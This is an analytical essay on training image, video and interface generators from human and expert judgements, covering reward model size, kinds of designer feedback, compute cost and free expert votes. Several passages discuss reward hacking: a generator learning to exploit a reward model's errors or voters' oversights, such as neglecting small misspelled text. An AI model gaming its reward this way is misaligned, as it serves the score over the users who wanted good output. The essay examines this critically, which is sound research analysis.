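A developer can also try to learn more from the same judgements. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) enlarged the reward model from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. They work for ByteDance, which makes two of the generators they trained, Seedream for images and Seedance for video.

The reward model takes as input the prompt, a new picture, a reference picture and written criteria. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the new picture is better. The reference is one of the best of up to 16 pictures that the generator made for the same prompt before this training, so the generator gets a higher reward for improving on its own earlier pictures. The reward model was also trained to give reasons, using examples from a stronger model. With an eight-billion-parameter reward model, training it to give reasons raised Seedream's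 score from 81.6 to 83.6.

The next table gives results by reward model size. The accuracy columns show how often the model predicted people's choices, first on unused pairs from its own dataset and then on pairs from older public collections. Human evaluators scored how well the images matched their prompts, out of 100. The video figure is the share of comparisons the trained generator won minus the share it lost.

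| Reward model | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, other data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Seedance 1.0, video from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1 billion | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28% |
| 2 billion | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4 billion | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41% |
| 8 billion | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26 billion | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49% |

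Larger reward models gave better generators in almost every case, as judged by people rather than another model. The image test has only 240 prompts, so a small gain, such as 73.0 to 73.6, may be chance, but Seedream's ten-point rise across the full range of reward model sizes probably isn't. If a larger reward model can learn this much more from human judgements, a developer whose generator has stopped improving can't conclude that it needs more of them.

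As with SoliReward, a model's accuracy on pairs from its own dataset was a poor predictor of how much it improved the generator. The four-billion model was less accurate on those pairs than the two-billion one, yet Seedream improved far more when trained with the four-billion model. Accuracy on the other datasets predicted the results better, though the four- and eight-billion models were equally accurate there and produced different generators.

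When Seedream's reward model grew from 8 billion to 26 billion parameters, the full generator improved by 3.2 points, while a version about a fifth of its size improved by 1.8. Wu and colleagues infer that better generators need better judges. That would be consistent with the finding that votes alone made Ideogram 4 worse.

They also argue that large reward models resist reward hacking because their scores remain varied late in training, whereas those of small ones become nearly uniform. Uniform scores could mean that the generator has collapsed into making one kind of high-scoring picture, but they could also mean that its pictures are all equally good. Nor do varied scores show that a judge is reliable, since one that scored at random would produce them throughout training.

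The variance of the reward also has to fall towards 0 as its average approaches 1, whether or not the pictures have become alike. The reward is a probability, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m can't have a variance above m(1 − m). That limit is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at a mean of 0.95. Falling variance is a useful reason to look at the pictures, but sustained variance doesn't prove that the reward is sound, contrary to the paper's claim.

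The human scores are better evidence that the generators really improved, at least at following prompts. Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics and motion to later work, and these are the qualities a developer would be most likely to want an art director or film editor to judge.

### No test with professional votes

No published experiment appears to have trained an image or video generator on increasing numbers of professionals' votes and measured the result. The closest test for an image generator is Emu's. Fine-tuning on 100 pictures chosen by specialists gave most of the benefit of fine-tuning on 2,000. But the pictures were examples to imitate, not votes, and ordinary annotators judged the outcome.

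The nearest evidence on professional votes comes from Peng and colleagues. Their scorer of interface designs gained less than one percentage point in accuracy from twenty times as many pooled comparisons, but they didn't use it to train a generator. They also trained each personal scorer on the same fixed number of comparisons, and left the effect of that number to later research.

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) trained a generator on designers' judgements, though that generator writes interface code, not images. The paper compared kinds of feedback, not amounts. Twenty-one designers at a large technology company each spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks. They ranked pairs of screens, wrote comments, drew marks on a screen with comments attached, or corrected the design themselves. A language model then applied the comments to the code, and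 the edited screen became the preferred one in a pair.

Six researchers later chose the better screen in a sample of these pairs without knowing the designers' verdicts.

| Kind of feedback | Screens with feedback | Researchers who agreed with the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Marks with comments | 181 | 63.6% |
| Corrected designs | 64 | 76.1% |

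Rankings were by far the quickest to collect, but the researchers' choices matched them no better than chance, partly because an automatic scorer had already removed the obviously bad screens. The corrections were the clearest, probably because a designer's fix leaves a visible difference between the two versions.

The study trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to train a generator. In comparisons by human judges, the marked-up screens gave the best results overall, although there were only 181 of them and collecting them took less than four hours of designers' time in total. The reward models were built from an existing interface scorer, which also labelled extra training pairs, so four hours would not be enough to build one from scratch. Even so, the result suggests that developers who buy only rankings from professionals may be buying the wrong kind of feedback,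 because a choice between two screens leaves out what designers can say about what is wrong with a screen and how to fix it.

### The cost of making pictures to judge

Pictures have to be generated before anyone can judge them, and that takes time. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) measured this time while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the GenEval reward, which involved no human judges. Each step used 8 prompts with 24 pictures each and took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Generating and scoring the pictures took 56% of that time, and updating the generator took most of the rest. A run of 100 steps took about 17 hours.

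This work is largely wasted on prompts whose 24 pictures all get nearly the same score. SPROUT records how much each prompt's pictures changed the generator, and fits a simple formula that predicts this from a prompt's words. It can then favour promising prompts among the 50,000 available, including untried ones, before making any pictures.

With this selection, the generator reached the final score of ordinary training in about 44% of the steps, although choosing the prompts made each step take 5% to 7% longer. Across the three runs, the reduction in steps ranged from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 2.6. The improvement was no longer statistically clear with 16 prompts per step or with 200 steps. Hu and colleagues tested only this one old and fairly small generator, but the same waste can occur wherever a method learns from differences within a group.

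The Arena runs were much larger. Each used 172,800 pictures, with 24 for each of 48 prompts at each of 150 steps, and ran on 32 graphics processors for FLUX.2-dev and 64 for Ideogram 4. The scaling curve has only one run at each point because Arena lacked the computing budget to train more generators, although it had enough votes to test the curve more thoroughly.

Data, reward design and computing therefore all limit progress, and a developer can partly make up for less of one with more or better of another. A larger reward model learns more from the same votes but takes longer to score each picture. Better prompts save generation time. On Arena's evidence, a developer with a few hundred thousand votes and no checklists would do better to write the checklists than to buy five million more votes. A developer who already has good checklists and a large reward model has fewer cheap improvements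 left, and might next try collecting more or better votes.

### If expert votes were free

Suppose every designer, photographer and film editor offered to vote on as many pictures as a developer wanted, for free. This would remove the third premise of the argument for a limit, that experts are too few or cost too much. Several obstacles would remain, and some depend on when the experts vote.

If experts vote before training, the developer still needs a reward model to stand in for them, and the generator can still learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Free votes make it easier to keep the reward model up to date, but someone still has to decide which new pictures the experts should see. For example, *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to the scorer of Ma and colleagues, adds 212,000 human comparisons of pictures from a recent leading generator, with separate labels for faithfulness and aesthetics.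 It also adapts the reward model to the way outputs change during reinforcement learning.

If experts instead judge every picture during training, no reward model is needed. In a run like Arena's, each step has 48 groups of 24 pictures. Each group contains 276 pairs, so a step needs 13,248 comparisons and the whole run about 2 million, fewer than Arena has already collected from the public. At the TASTE designers' pace of 24 seconds per comparison, a thousand designers working at once would need about five minutes per step and 13 hours for the run. Paying them their normal rate would cost about $1.2 million. The work would have to be repeated for the next generator, but neither the time nor the cost is absurd.

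Under live judging, the generator would have no reward model to exploit, but it could still exploit the experts' mistakes. A designer who looks at two posters for 24 seconds can miss a misspelled line at the bottom, so a generator rewarded with votes for striking pictures may learn to neglect such lines. Votes also cover only what the developer asks about. Zhu and colleagues list several things designers care about that TASTE did not collect, including legibility for people with poor eyesight, consistency with a brand and suitability for the audience. A checklist would still be useful for many of these.

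The experts would also still disagree. The developer would have to choose between one popular style and several styles that users can select, no matter how many votes it had.

If the experts were free, the computing cost would hardly change, because the generator would still have to produce the 172,800 pictures and learn from them. It might even rise, since a developer with plenty of votes would want more pictures for the experts to compare.

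Finally, experts can only vote on the pictures the generator makes. If all 24 posters have clumsy lettering, the experts can pick the least clumsy, and training will improve the generator's lettering slightly. Zhang and Liu's results on spatial relations show that practice on easier prompts can sometimes help a generator succeed at requests it had always failed. When it doesn't, the generator needs better examples, which a designer can supply by correcting a poster. In the interface study, a correction took about three and a half minutes and a ranking took about 12 seconds.
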